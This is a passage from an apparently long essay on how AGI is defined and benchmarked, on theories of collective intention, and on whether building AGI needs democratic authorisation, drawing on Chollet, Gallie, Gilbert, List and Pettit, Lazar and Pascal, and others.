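Both sides have a point because they are testing different things. ARC Prize's harness tests a model with as little help as possible, while OpenAI's tests the product that people will use. For anyone concerned about AI's effects on society, the higher score is probably more relevant, since users will give a model whatever software makes it most capable. But a score from one harness can't be fairly compared with a score from the other. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. TNW, which had made this comparison itself, later explained that the fair comparison was 62.7% against 7.8%.

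The human standard is also less clear than it looks. OpenAI estimates from the logs that the average human tester scored 48%, even though ARC Prize says that humans can solve all the games. If that estimate is right, and the sets of games are comparable, Astra beat the average tester even with the standard harness.

None of this would satisfy Chollet's criterion. No existing benchmark could show that AGI had arrived, because someone might later devise a new one that people found easy and AI could not solve, and that alone would disprove the claim. ARC Prize said it was "not claiming" that Astra was AGI, partly because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and it is already considering what to test next.

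Before Astra appeared, Aguilera Briones compared DeepMind's, Hendrycks's and Chollet's approaches and concluded that they measure three different quantities. People would learn more about Astra from more testing, but not which quantity to care about.

### Should researchers give up the goal?

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues think AI researchers should stop treating AGI as their guiding goal. They describe six traps that talk of AGI makes worse:

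1. An illusion of consensus arises when people share a word and assume they share a goal, so that they never argue about which goal to choose. Journalists and marketing departments add to it by repeating claims about AGI without asking what the speaker means.
2. Bad science becomes easier when researchers borrow everyday words for human abilities without checking that they fit. One group took a model's skill at linking objects to a wider visual context as evidence of "imagination".
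3. Researchers presume that a goal is neutral when they treat a political or ethical choice as a technical one. Proposals to measure "universal intelligence" do this by leaving unexamined the social aims behind the measure.
4. In a goal lottery, luck and incentives decide which goals researchers adopt. Many chase the top score on a popular benchmark because it brings prestige and funding, although such scores are a poor guide to how a system performs in real use.
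5. Generality debt, the postponing of decisions about what a tool is for, also makes the tool harder to test. Engineers normally test a product under its standard operating conditions, which is hard if the product is supposed to work in any environment.
6. Exclusion becomes normal when a few people set goals for everyone else. Many proponents expect AGI to serve countless communities, but the reported profit test was an agreement between two companies.

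Most of these problems are older than the current interest in AGI, and researchers would presumably still chase benchmark scores if they stopped using the term. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues claim that AGI makes the traps worse. They give examples but do not measure the effect, so the claim is plausible but hard to verify. Their case is probably strongest on the illusion of consensus, as the reactions to Astra illustrate.

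"Stop Treating 'AGI' as the North-Star Goal of AI Research" recommends that researchers state their goals much more specifically, pursue many goals by many routes, and involve more communities and disciplines in choosing them. It takes seriously the objection that AGI is a good goal that merely needs a better definition, and acknowledges that "Levels of AGI" avoids some of the traps by separating disagreements about goals, predictions and risks.

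Their rebuttal gives three reasons for abandoning the goal anyway. First, people usually want AGI as a goal because it would unify the field, which conflicts with having many specific goals. Second, "intelligence" and "generality" have such appealing associations that even a careful definition would feed hype. Third, people who pursue AGI tend to lose sight of human needs. If the field must have one overarching goal, they suggest supporting and benefiting people.

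The first reason will persuade only those who already accept their recommendations. The second is better, because companies can exploit the associations of "AGI" however carefully researchers define it. But "benefiting human beings" is at least as vague as "AGI", and OpenAI already says it wants to benefit humanity. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues seem to recognise this, since they want inclusive public deliberation to settle what counts as a benefit. People would still disagree, but about a more useful question.

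### Confusion or a conflict of values?

*Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) argues that people disagree about more than how to use the word AGI, because intelligence is what philosophers call a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates. Calling someone brave, for example, describes how they face danger and also praises them for it. Similarly, someone who calls a system intelligent has to decide which behaviour is worth having.

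Definitions of AGI depend on several value judgments. One is whether to measure economic value. The computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed an "employment test", in which AI would approach human level as it became able to do more of the jobs that people do. This test leaves out raising one's own children, which is difficult and important but unpaid. Another is whether AGI needs a body. The Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak suggested asking a machine to go into an average American home and make coffee, whereas a definition by DeepMind researchers excludes physical tasks. A third is whether to judge only results or also require human-like processes, such as consciousness or learning as children do.

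Even the careful scoring by Hendrycks and colleagues depends on judgments about what matters. They give hearing the same weight as reasoning, a tenth of the total score each. A deaf professor would lose much of the tenth for hearing, though nobody would conclude that she lacked general intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues could reasonably reply that they are measuring machines and want to cover the whole range of human abilities, but choosing to cover that range is also a judgment that can't be made from statistics alone.

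In 1956 the philosopher W. B. Gallie explained such disagreements by arguing that some concepts, including art, democracy and social justice, are "essentially contested", meaning that people who fully understand them will keep disagreeing about how to apply them. He imagined a championship that goes to the team that plays best, with no points to count. One team bowls fast, another bowls with a clever swerve, and each team's supporters sincerely believe that theirs is the right way to play. More matches would give the supporters more to argue about but would not produce a winner they all accepted.

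For Gallie, an essentially contested concept must express approval of some achievement. The achievement must have several parts, which rivals can rank differently, and it must be open to revision as circumstances change. The rivals must know that others contest their use of the concept, and they must all trace it back to an example whose authority they accept. Gallie also thought it should be plausible that their competition helps to sustain or improve the original achievement.

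AGI meets most of these conditions, but it may not have a shared example. The human mind is the obvious candidate, but OpenAI compares AI with workers, Hendrycks and colleagues with an educated adult, and ARC Prize with members of the public playing unfamiliar games. Aguilera Briones leaves open whether AGI fully qualifies, and argues only that more evidence about what AI can do cannot be expected to end the dispute.

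To check how much of the dispute is confusion, one can drop the word "AGI" and see what people still disagree about. The two uses of "competent AGI" would cause no trouble if Forrester and DeepMind each described the system they had in mind, and the comparison between Astra and Sol would stop being misleading if people named the harness. But people would still disagree about whether AI should replace workers and whether caring for people matters as much as proving theorems. Some of the remaining disagreement comes more from conflicting interests than from conflicting values. OpenAI would have gained from an early declaration of AGI and Microsoft from a late one, whatever either company thought intelligence was.

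### Progress without a definition

Defenders of the labs can reply that science has often advanced towards goals that nobody could define. Doctors seek health and biologists study life, though neither group agrees on a definition. An early definition can also mislead people. The chemist Antoine Lavoisier believed that all acids contained oxygen, and gave the element a name meaning "acid-former". Humphry Davy's experiments around 1810 indicated that hydrochloric acid contained none. Chemists have since learned a great deal about acids while revising their definition several times.

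AI is another example of how researchers can make progress without knowing exactly where it will end. Its founders never agreed on what intelligence was, yet the field has gone from struggling with simple sentences to solving open problems in mathematics.

Research on artificial general intelligence can be worthwhile without an agreed definition, but the lack of one makes it hard for people outside the labs to judge whether to support the goal. Doctors may not agree on what health is, but a patient who consents to an operation can ask what it should achieve and how often it fails. Chemists could revise their definition of an acid without changing anyone's financial obligations, but a vague term works badly in a contract or a law, where people need to know when the condition has been met.

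### Acting without agreement on AGI

People who cannot agree on a single goal can pursue several. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues suggest dividing computing power more evenly among different aims and approaches. They cite research in which diverse groups solve problems better than uniform ones, and they consider pluralism healthy in a society whose members have different values. They also acknowledge that collective action on problems like the climate crisis may require consensus.

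Pluralism works well when groups can pursue their own goals without stopping others from doing the same. A team working on weather forecasting doesn't need the approval of a team studying proteins. Pursuing AGI, however, might interfere with other projects. If a lab built a system that replaced most workers or escaped human control, people who had chosen different goals would suffer the effects too, so letting everyone pursue their own goal would in practice favour the lab. The research community also has no authority to redistribute computing power that belongs to private companies.

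In the 1990s, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described another way to proceed, which he called an incompletely theorised agreement. People accept a particular decision without agreeing on the principle behind it. One person may want to protect a wetland because it is God's creation and another because it prevents floods, and they can vote for the same law without agreeing about religion. Sunstein thought judges often decide cases this way, and that such agreements let people with deep disagreements live together and show one another respect.

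He also observed that agreement can be incomplete in the opposite direction, as people may all endorse freedom of speech in a constitution but disagree about what it protects. Support for AGI is often similar, with people endorsing the general goal but disagreeing about nearly every case. Courts can settle constitutional cases as they arise. The expert panel that OpenAI and Microsoft announced in 2025 would have been something like a court for AGI, but it apparently lost its purpose within six months.

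People seem more likely to agree on particular cases. Those who disagree about whether Astra is AGI can still agree that outsiders should test any model able to break into companies' networks, even if some fear a takeover by machines and others fear fraud. Todd recommends talking about specific abilities, such as automating AI research, which could matter a great deal before any system is fully general. The Sanders and Casar bill partly does this by listing dangerous capacities that a court could look for. OpenAI and Microsoft agreed on when the payments would end once they stopped tying the end date to AGI.

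People can agree on a decision about AGI for different reasons, but their agreement lasts only while those reasons support the same decision. Suppose one person backs a pause on AGI because the labs cannot yet control their systems, and another because she doesn't want machines to take over most human work. If a lab then proved it could control its system, the first would want to end the pause and the second would not. They would have to argue about what AI is for, which their agreement had let them avoid.

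## What it would be for a society to intend something

When the head of a lab says "we intend to build AGI", "we" refers to the company. If a president said the same about a whole country, it would be less clear who had the intention, or whether anyone did. A collective intention is one that a group holds as a group. Philosophers have mostly studied small cases, such as two people going for a walk together, and their accounts differ greatly on what it would take for a country, let alone humanity, to have such an intention.

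### More than many people wanting the same thing

"We sang the national anthem" can mean that each of us sang it, perhaps alone and on different days, or that we sang it together. Ludwig (2007), in *Foundations of Social Reality in Collective Intentional Behavior*, calls these the distributive and the collective readings. Each American could intend that AGI be built without the United States collectively intending it.

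Ludwig quotes an example from the philosopher John Searle in which people sitting in a park run to a shelter because it has started to rain. On another day, dancers in an outdoor ballet make the same movements because the choreography requires it. The people in the rain each have their own intention, which doesn't depend on what the others do, whereas the dancers intend to perform something together. An onlooker could not tell the two cases apart by adding up the individual movements or the individual wishes to reach the shelter.

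Acquiescence is also different from collective intention. Millions of people use chatbots and don't protest against the labs, but many may not know that the labs are trying to build AGI, or may see no way to object. Silence can count as agreement, as when the chair of a meeting asks whether anyone objects, but only if people know what they are being asked and can answer.

Consensus is agreement in opinion, and a group can have it without intending anything. Everyone might agree that a machine to cure all diseases would be wonderful while nobody planned to build one. A group can also form an intention without consensus, as when a parliament commits a country to a new railway by a one-vote majority.

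Finally, many people can produce an outcome that none of them intends. Drivers who all leave early to avoid the traffic may cause a jam at seven instead of eight. AGI could conceivably arrive this way, if researchers who were each improving a narrow tool found that the tools formed a general system when combined. The frontier labs do intend to build AGI, but their competition may be pushing them to build it faster than any of them wants.

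The idea that a people can have a will of its own is much older than these distinctions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* traces it to Aristotle and Jean-Jacques Rousseau. In *The Social Contract* (1762), Rousseau distinguished the will of all, which is the sum of people's private interests, from the general will, which aims at the common interest. Suppose a country votes on AGI. Investors vote for it because their shares would rise, and translators vote against it because they would lose their jobs. Counting these votes gives the will of all. Rousseau wanted each citizen to consider instead whether the proposal would be good for the whole community. An investor who expected mass unemployment might then vote against AGI.

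Rousseau was right that a vote cast for private reasons is poor evidence of what people want to do together. But nobody can tell from a ballot whether the voter was considering the common good or their own interests, and people who sincerely consider the common good may still disagree about it. Rousseau thought that the minority had then been mistaken about the general will, which is hard to accept when the vote is close and the experts are divided too.

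### Four accounts

In *Collective Intentions and Actions*, first published in 1990, Searle (2010) argues that collective intentions are a basic kind of mental state that we can't analyse as a sum of individual intentions. An American-football player who blocks an opponent intends his block as part of the team's play. Searle calls this a we-intention. He locates it in the player's mind, because a society consists only of individuals and has no mind of its own.

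On this account, a society would intend to build AGI only if its members thought of themselves as building it together. An engineer would write code, and a taxpayer would pay for computers, as part of "our" building AGI. Searle also thinks people can have a we-intention even if they are badly wrong about everyone else. The founder of a lab could sincerely think "we, humanity, are building AGI" when nobody outside the company had any such thought. Humanity would not collectively intend to build AGI just because the founder had that we-intention.

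Michael Bratman tries to construct shared intentions from ordinary personal ones. As Gilbert (2009), in *Shared intention and personal intentions*, restates his 1993 account, you and I intend to do something together if:

1. I intend that we do it, and you intend that we do it.
2. Each of us intends that we do it because of both these intentions, and by way of detailed plans that mesh.
3. All of this is common knowledge between us, so that each of us knows it, knows that the other knows it, and so on.

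Plans mesh if people can carry them all out together. If I plan to paint our whole house red and you plan to paint the whole house blue, our plans don't mesh. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Bratman does not explicitly require the plans to mesh already, so we might still share an intention to paint the house while we argue about the colour. But each of us must intend that our plans will mesh.

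No large country could meet these conditions for AGI if they applied to every citizen. Some people would want the army to control it, others would want to give it away, and many would have no intention about it. Bratman allows that his conditions may be sufficient without being necessary, so there could be other ways to share an intention. For example, citizens might share an intention to follow a procedure, such as electing a parliament and abiding by its decisions, and the parliament would then decide about AGI.

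Margaret Gilbert objects that personal intentions, however well they mesh, leave out what people owe one another. In her example, Queenie and Rom are walking to town to shop when Queenie announces that she is going no further. Rom feels that she can't decide that by herself. If they had only matching personal intentions, she could decide that, because people are free to change their own intentions.

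Gilbert therefore thinks people share an intention when they are jointly committed to intend something "as a body". They make this commitment when each openly expresses readiness to commit all of them together, and everyone knows the others have done so. They must then act, as far as they can, like a single body with that intention. Each owes it to the others to do their part, and none can cancel the commitment alone unless they have agreed otherwise.

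Gilbert thinks a shared intention can survive even when nobody personally wants to carry it out. On her view, two hikers who have each secretly decided to stop halfway up a hill still intend, together, to reach the top. *Intuitions about joint commitment* quotes Bratman's reply that the shared intention is gone once one hiker has changed his mind. If Gilbert is right, a country could still intend to build AGI after most of its citizens had privately turned against it. That may describe some government programmes fairly, but it would make collective intention a poor guide to what people currently want.

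Gilbert says her account can also cover very large populations whose members are united only by some common feature, such as living in the same country. To form an intention about AGI, they would still need some way to express their readiness to one another. Voting for a party that promised to build AGI might count, though voters choose parties for many reasons.

Christian List and Philip Pettit start from how a group is organised. Their book *Group Agency* (2011), as quoted in Dai's *Beyond Personhood* (2024), defines an agent as something that represents how things are, is motivated towards how they should be, and can act when the two don't match. A well-organised group can meet all three conditions through its rules and offices. A society could intend AGI in this sense even if many of its citizens were indifferent. Its institutions would assess whether AGI was feasible, adopt it as a goal,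 and adjust laws and spending until they achieved it.

Butterfill (2025) argues that different kinds of shared intention may need different theories. That seems plausible, since two people on a walk have little in common with a legislature. List and Pettit's account fits a large society best, because it doesn't require millions of people to have the same thought. But to act on citizens' judgements, a society's institutions must combine them into a coherent view, which can be surprisingly difficult.

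### When majorities contradict one another

List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call the difficulty the discursive dilemma. Suppose a society consists of three equal groups, and everyone agrees that it should build AGI if and only if AGI would be both beneficial and controllable. The optimists think it would be both. The worriers think it would be beneficial but not controllable, and the doubters think the reverse.

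| | Beneficial? | Controllable? | Build it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimists | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Worriers | Yes | No | No |
| Doubters | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each citizen's views are consistent, but the majority views, taken together, are not. If the society adopted all of them, it would believe that both of its conditions for building AGI were met and also that it should not build AGI.

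Under a conclusion-based procedure, people answer only whether to build AGI, and here the result is no. Under a premise-based procedure, they answer separately on each condition and the group then applies the rule, which gives yes. The same opinions therefore lead to different decisions depending on the procedure.

The premise-based procedure gives the society reasons it can state publicly and apply to later cases. If majorities are usually right about each condition, the procedure is also likely to reach the right answer. But in this case it would lead the society to build AGI even though two-thirds of its members thought an essential condition had not been met.

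A society that votes on premises could even approve something that everyone opposed. In an example from List and Pettit, three employees consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They will do so only if the danger is serious, the device works and they can bear the loss. Each doubts a different condition, so two out of three accept each condition, although all three oppose the sacrifice. If our society added a third condition, that AGI's benefits would reach everyone, and each group doubted a different one, a premise-based vote would lead it to build AGI even though every citizen opposed doing so.

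The conclusion-based procedure seems safer for a step that may be irreversible, because a society that declines to build AGI can usually reconsider. Proponents of AGI would answer that people may die of curable diseases in the meantime. The refusal could also be fragile, like any agreement among people who have different reasons for it. If a lab satisfied those who worry about control, a majority would then favor building.

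List and Pettit prove that the problem isn't peculiar to majority voting. They consider procedures that meet three conditions:

1. The procedure works for every combination of views that people could hold, as long as each person's own views are complete and logically coherent.
2. It treats all people equally, so it doesn't matter who holds which view.
3. It treats all questions equally. The group's answer to each question depends only on people's answers to that question, and in the same way for every question.

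A procedure for combining people's judgments into a group's judgments might be expected to work for any combination of consistent individual views, treat all members alike, and settle every question by the same rule, using only members' answers to that question. No procedure that meets all three conditions can guarantee that the group will answer every question, avoid contradicting itself and accept whatever follows from its own answers. This holds even when the only questions are whether one thing is true, whether another is true, and whether both are. It doesn't mean societies always contradict themselves, because people's views may happen to fit together.

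A society can avoid the dilemma by giving something up. It might hope that people's disagreements will fall along a single scale. If the doubters decided that AGI would be neither beneficial nor controllable, the groups would run from the most favourable to the least, with the worriers in the middle. On each question, a majority would then agree with the worriers that AGI would be beneficial but not controllable. The majority view would be consistent, and the society would not build AGI. Discussion might order people's views this way, but List and Pettit are cautious about assuming so.

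Alternatively, one person or a small committee could decide whenever the majorities conflicted. That would produce a coherent answer, but some people's judgements would count for more than others'. The premise-based procedure treats people equally but gives priority to some questions, and people may disagree about which should come first. Someone who is sure that we shouldn't build AGI, but thinks it would be beneficial, may infer that it isn't controllable. Whoever chooses the premises could therefore determine the result.

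The society could also require a larger majority. By List and Pettit's result, a group deciding three questions avoids contradicting itself if it endorses only answers with more than two-thirds support. In the example, every majority is exactly two-thirds, so the society would reach no view about benefit, control or whether to build. If the labs were free to continue in the meantime, this indecision would favour them.

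### Companies, states, rivals and humanity

A company is probably the easiest case. Morrison and Mota describe a "corporate mind" as a set of long-lasting beliefs and intentions that drives what an organisation does. In this sense, a lab intends to build AGI if it has made AGI its stated goal and keeps working towards it as employees come and go. This is true even if some of its engineers care only about their salaries. But the intention is the company's, not humanity's, even if the company's charter promises to benefit humanity.

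A state can also form an intention, as the United States did with the Apollo programme. Congress funded it year after year, NASA turned the goal into contracts and schedules, and the effort continued after President Kennedy's death in 1963. Members of Congress vote individually, but only Congress can pass a law, and Stoutland (2008) points out that such an act is hard to reduce to the acts of individuals.

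Yet polls during the 1960s generally found that most Americans did not think Apollo was worth what it cost. On List and Pettit's account, the United States still intended to reach the Moon, but on Searle's it is much less clear that the American people did. In a publicly funded AGI programme, elected representatives could likewise adopt a goal that most of their voters would have rejected. President Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins" expresses a wish to be ahead, but it commits the country to much less than Apollo's budgets did.

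Rival labs can have the same goal without sharing an intention. Tieffenbach recounts Searle's example of business-school graduates who have learned from Adam Smith that they can best help humanity by pursuing their own interests. Each sets out to do so, knowing the others will too, but they aren't acting together. Labs that each hope to benefit humanity by being first to build AGI are in much the same position. Bratman (2014) contrasts shared activity with "mere strategic interaction", in which people only respond to what they expect others to do. The labs' plans also fail to mesh, because only one can be first.

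Labs could still form a shared intention about something narrower, such as the pace of development. When Anthropic promised to admit outside evaluators and OpenAI promised to match it, each made a separate commitment. Gilbert stresses that one party's conditional promise, followed by the other's acceptance of the condition, does not create a joint commitment. If the labs had made one, neither could withdraw alone, and each would have standing to rebuke the other for breaking it. The White House Accord comes closer because the companies all signed the same text, but each is responsible only for its own models.

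Humanity is the hardest case. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality*, sceptics start from the thought that groups don't seem to have minds or brains, so it is hard to see how they could have intentions. Ludwig gives a stronger version. He thinks a mental state must either be conscious or be able to produce conscious states, and he sees no reason to believe that groups have a consciousness of their own. Those who accept group agents can still doubt that humanity is one, for the simpler reason that it has no procedure for deciding about AGI and no office to carry out a decision.

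Institutions might create what is missing. In 1959 the World Health Assembly, where governments vote on health policy, adopted the goal of eradicating smallpox, and in 1980 declared success. The United States and the Soviet Union both supported the campaign during the Cold War. The assembly could keep the goal, check progress and change its methods, so it had the features that List and Pettit look for.

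A sceptic could say that the assembly had this intention and humanity didn't, since most people had no part in the decision. That seems right, at least if people can have an intention only when they have some way to influence it. An institution can give humanity a means of forming an intention, but it has to do more than pass a resolution in humanity's name. If the leading states ignored the resolution, or nobody affected by it could challenge it, humanity would have gained little more than someone to speak for it. The sceptic can agree that such an institution could help people act together without accepting a new kind of mind. Ludwig thinks we can understand collective action through the intentions of individuals.

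### Intending something wrong

A collective intention does not make an action right. Many countries have intended to conquer their neighbours, sometimes with enthusiastic public support. Rousseau said the general will is always right, but he also thought the people can be deceived about what it is. This distinction protects the general will from error, but it also means a society can never know from a vote that it has found the general will.

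Gilbert accepts that two people can share an intention to do something evil. Each then owes it to the other to play their part, in the special sense that the other has standing to demand it, but neither ought to do it all things considered. She treats agreements made under threat similarly. If I make you agree to play tennis by threatening to blow up your house, we share an intention to play, and you owe me the game, though you may be justified in not turning up. Bratman thinks I would not be entitled to the game at all. Both accept that we share the intention, and neither thinks it settles what you should do.

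Even on Gilbert's view, people who share an intention owe it only to one another to carry it out. If Americans jointly committed themselves to building AGI, an American lab might owe it to the others not to quit without their agreement. But the commitment would not give anyone the right to expose people in Brazil to the danger, since they never joined it, and it would not justify exposing American children either.

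However, a society that can form intentions may be responsible for them. Dai quotes three conditions that List and Pettit set for holding an agent responsible: the agent faces a morally significant choice, can understand and judge the evidence, and has enough control to choose. A country that met these conditions and decided to build AGI could not blame everything that followed on its engineers. Humanity doesn't yet meet the conditions because it has no way to choose as a group. Responsibility for pursuing AGI therefore rests mainly with the labs and the governments that could stop them.

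The fact that no society has intended what the labs are doing doesn't by itself make it wrong. No society collectively decided to have the printing press, and few people think Gutenberg should have sought public approval before building it.

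## Whether building general AI needs the public's authorisation

Authorisation is a decision, made in advance by those entitled to make it, that a project may go ahead. A patient authorises an operation before the surgeon begins, and a good result doesn't make up for skipping that step. If Gutenberg didn't need public approval for the printing press, anyone who thinks frontier labs need it for AGI has to explain what makes AGI different.

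People who think building AGI requires the public's authorisation give two main reasons. One is that citizens should govern the life they share, and the other is that nobody should expose everyone else to grave danger without their consent. Someone could accept either reason and reject the other. The first would apply even to a perfectly safe AGI, since it might still transform a country whose citizens never chose it.

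### The argument from self-government

In *AGI and Democracy*, Lazar and Pascal (2023) ask whether democracies should allow anyone to pursue AGI. Lazar is a philosopher, and Pascal worked on AI policy in the Biden White House. The essay's cover gives the date as March 2023, but the text treats 2023 as a finished year. An earlier version, *Can Democracy Survive Artificial General Intelligence?* (Lazar and Pascal, 2024), appeared in February 2024, so March 2024 is more likely. Their main argument goes like this:

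1. In a democracy the people are sovereign. They stand as equals and govern together, at least through representatives.
2. AGI could do more than any earlier innovation to reshape the economy, politics, culture and communities they share.
3. AGI's arrival isn't inevitable. Building it is a choice.
4. At present, a few people at very few companies are making that choice.
5. A company's board cannot adequately represent everyone whose life AGI would change.
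6. So it is undemocratic to let these companies pursue AGI on their own.

Lazar and Pascal call the conclusion self-evident, but it depends on the unstated premise that a choice that would change people's shared life this much belongs to the people, no matter who is able to make it. But democracies leave many important choices to private companies. Smartphone makers, for example, changed how people work, meet and follow politics, and few would say they usurped anyone's authority.

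The best defence of the missing premise is probably the scale of the change. People can govern themselves without having a part in the release of a new phone, but they can hardly claim to if they had no part in a change as large as a new constitution. Nobody can say exactly where the line falls between the two, but that doesn't matter if the labs' leaders are right about AGI, because it would then be far past the line. Someone who expects AGI to be a modest improvement on office software can reject the second premise, though they would also have to disbelieve much of what the labs tell investors.

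The labs could instead deny that AGI's arrival is a choice, because if any one of them stopped, a rival would carry on. But Lazar and Pascal point to human cloning as a technology that people chose to hold back. And if no company can make the choice alone, that seems to be a reason for governments to make it, since a law binds all the companies in a country. According to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, Demis Hassabis said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries had paused too. A national law could not assure him that other countries had paused.

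Lazar and Pascal think public debate has focused on guardrails and skipped the question of whether to give AGI a "greenlight". Besides a yes vote, they would want a well-funded public developer that works only in the public interest, because they expect investors who have put tens of billions of dollars into a lab to set its agenda, whatever its corporate structure.

### Would a safe AGI leave people in charge?

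Lazar and Pascal think AGI could end democracy even if researchers solved the problem of control, so that it did exactly what people told it to do. If AGI is better than most people at all cognitive tasks, it will probably be better at writing, applying and enforcing rules. Clubs, schools and employers would have good reason to let it do so, and so would the agencies that run transport, health care and elections. Once people relied on it to carry out tasks, they would be tempted to let it choose the tasks, and eventually to let it set society's priorities.

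Putting a person in charge of the system might not help. Lazar and Pascal cite decades of research on automation, including a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge. She pointed out that automation leaves people to step in when something goes wrong, but takes away the practice they need to do it well. Officials who had stopped making decisions might be able to overrule AGI without knowing when they should.

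The argument doesn't quite fit their definition of AGI, which only requires a system to perform at least as well as the median human. The median human has never drafted a tax law, and no treasury would give that work to a machine with the same level of skill. The argument seems to depend on a system that outperforms experienced officials, or one so cheap that people accept worse decisions.

Citizens already delegate power. Many countries let central banks set interest rates, and few people think this ends democracy. But a parliament can take that power back, and plenty of economists outside the bank understand its decisions well enough to criticise them. Lazar and Pascal fear that with AGI people would lose both safeguards. This is a prediction about habits and may be wrong. If it's right, a vote to build AGI could be one of the last that mattered, and today's majority has no obvious right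 to take the power to decide from later voters. A single authorisation would then not be enough, and people would also need institutions that could withdraw it.

### Exposing everyone to danger

The leaders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic have all signed a statement that advanced AI poses a risk of human extinction, as Aguirre points out. If a man stored explosives in the cellar of a block of flats, his neighbours could object even if he thought an explosion unlikely and promised them a share of his profits. They would bear the danger, so he shouldn't decide alone whether it was worth it. On this view, the labs are likewise deciding alone to put everyone at risk.

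A strict rule against imposing risks without consent would forbid nearly everything. Every driver puts pedestrians in some danger, and no driver could get everyone's permission. In 2003 the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson suggested a more workable rule, under which exposing someone to a risk is acceptable if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Driving roughly meets this standard, since most people gain from roads, any one driver creates little danger, legislatures set speed limits, and insurers pay many of the people who get hurt.

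AGI would pass less easily. A few people own most of the labs, but nobody could opt out of the danger, and no insurer could compensate anyone for extinction. The size of the harm also matters. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing eight billion people amounts, on average, to eight million deaths. The true chance may be far lower, as a lab could argue, but the lab profits from taking the risk, which is a good reason for somebody else to make the estimate.

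Consent to building AGI would have to be collective, as it is when a legislature sets a speed limit, because if every person had to consent, one refusal would stop AGI for everybody. The argument for requiring consent based on risk is more limited than the one based on self-government. If researchers proved that AGI was safe, people could no longer object that it was dangerous, but they could still object that they hadn't been consulted.

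### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that Aguirre co-founded, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, a short appeal that combines the two concerns. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until there is also "strong public buy-in". It doesn't cover AGI that falls short of superintelligence.

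The signatories disagree about most other things. Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'* lists Geoffrey Hinton, the conservative commentator Steve Bannon, and Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser, among them. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* gave an early count of more than 50,000 signatures. By 26 July 2026 the counter on the statement's website had reached 71,390, including 5,000 from the same petition by the campaign group Ekō. Because these people chose to sign, the total can't show how many others agree with them.

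Stuart Russell, another signatory, described the statement as "simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures". That covers the condition about scientific consensus but leaves out public buy-in. Under the proposed prohibition, a superintelligence that every expert considered safe would still be illegal if the public didn't want it. The organisers evidently care about public buy-in too, since they complained in the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* that companies were going ahead without "broad public consent".

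"Buy-in" is a vaguer standard than authorisation, and it can come after a decision, as it often does when managers seek it from their staff. The statement has no rule for who would measure public support, whether a poll would be enough, or how much support counts as "strong". A government that disliked the result could wait for an advertising campaign to change it. The vagueness probably helped Bannon and Rice both sign, but a legislature would have to replace it with a procedure.

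### Access to AI and control over it

Companies that say they are democratising AI usually mean something quite different from what Lazar and Pascal want. Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023), in *Democratising AI*, separate four meanings:

- Democratising use lets more people use AI, for example through cheap chatbots.
- Democratising development lets more people build or modify it. More than 1,000 volunteers helped to make BLOOM, a language model that works in 46 languages.
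- Democratising profits spreads the money. Under one proposal, the Windfall Clause, a company would bind itself to give away part of its profits in any year when they exceeded a level such as 1% of world output.
- Democratising governance spreads influence over whether, how and by whom AI should be used, developed and shared.

Widening access to AI can conflict with governing it democratically. A program that finds new drugs can also find poisons for chemical weapons, so citizens might decide to let only a few researchers use it. Seger and colleagues think democratic governance should take precedence, because wider access is desirable only if the people it affects want it. They don't expect everyone to agree with the resulting decisions, but they want people to accept that the process was fair and well considered.

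Sam Altman has written that access to AGI, its benefits and its governance should be "widely and fairly shared". A company could share access and benefits but not governance by giving everyone a free account and a monthly payment. People might be much better off, but they would still have had no part in deciding whether to build AGI. Democracy depends on a fair and equal procedure for making collective decisions, as New Global Politics' *Democratizing AI* argues.

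### Himmelreich's case against participation

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich doubts that more public participation would improve decisions about AI. Himmelreich (2022), in *Against "Democratizing AI"*, gives five objections:

1. The call for participation doesn't answer any real demand for legitimacy.
2. Participation would duplicate institutions that already exist.
3. It would use so many resources that it would lead to new injustices.
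4. It is morally short-sighted, so it would create oversights and moral problems of its own.
5. It is the wrong kind of remedy for the injustices that prompt people to ask for it.

The most serious objection for Lazar and Pascal is about legitimacy. One could argue that governments need democratic legitimacy because they can tax and imprison people, whereas OpenAI can't force anyone to use its products. But people who never used AGI could still lose their jobs to it or die in a catastrophe it caused. A company that could do this to them would have power much like a state's, even if it never gave them orders.

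Himmelreich could answer that factories also affect people who never buy their goods, and that societies control pollution through environmental agencies without a public vote on every factory. He thinks the way to democratise AI is to make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic. That would be a good way to supervise the labs, but agencies usually carry out purposes set by a legislature, so somebody still has to decide whether the agency's job is to make AGI safe or to prevent it.

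His objections about cost and duplication apply less to a single parliamentary decision than to participation throughout the design of AI, which Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025) advocate in *The Right to AI*. They propose that communities help set the objectives of AI systems and decide which risks are acceptable, through local AI councils and public audits. Lazar and Pascal can defend a vote on AGI without defending all of these proposals. In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) accept that democratising AI may have drawbacks, but consider eight common arguments against it misconceptions.

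### Printing, enterprise and the cost of delay

The public never voted on whether to develop printing or the internet. If inventors had needed permission, rulers who feared new ideas might have refused it, and so might the public, since nobody could foresee most of the benefits. Where printers did need permission, the results were often bad. In seventeenth-century England, the authorities used licensing to suppress books they disliked, until Parliament let the law lapse in 1695.

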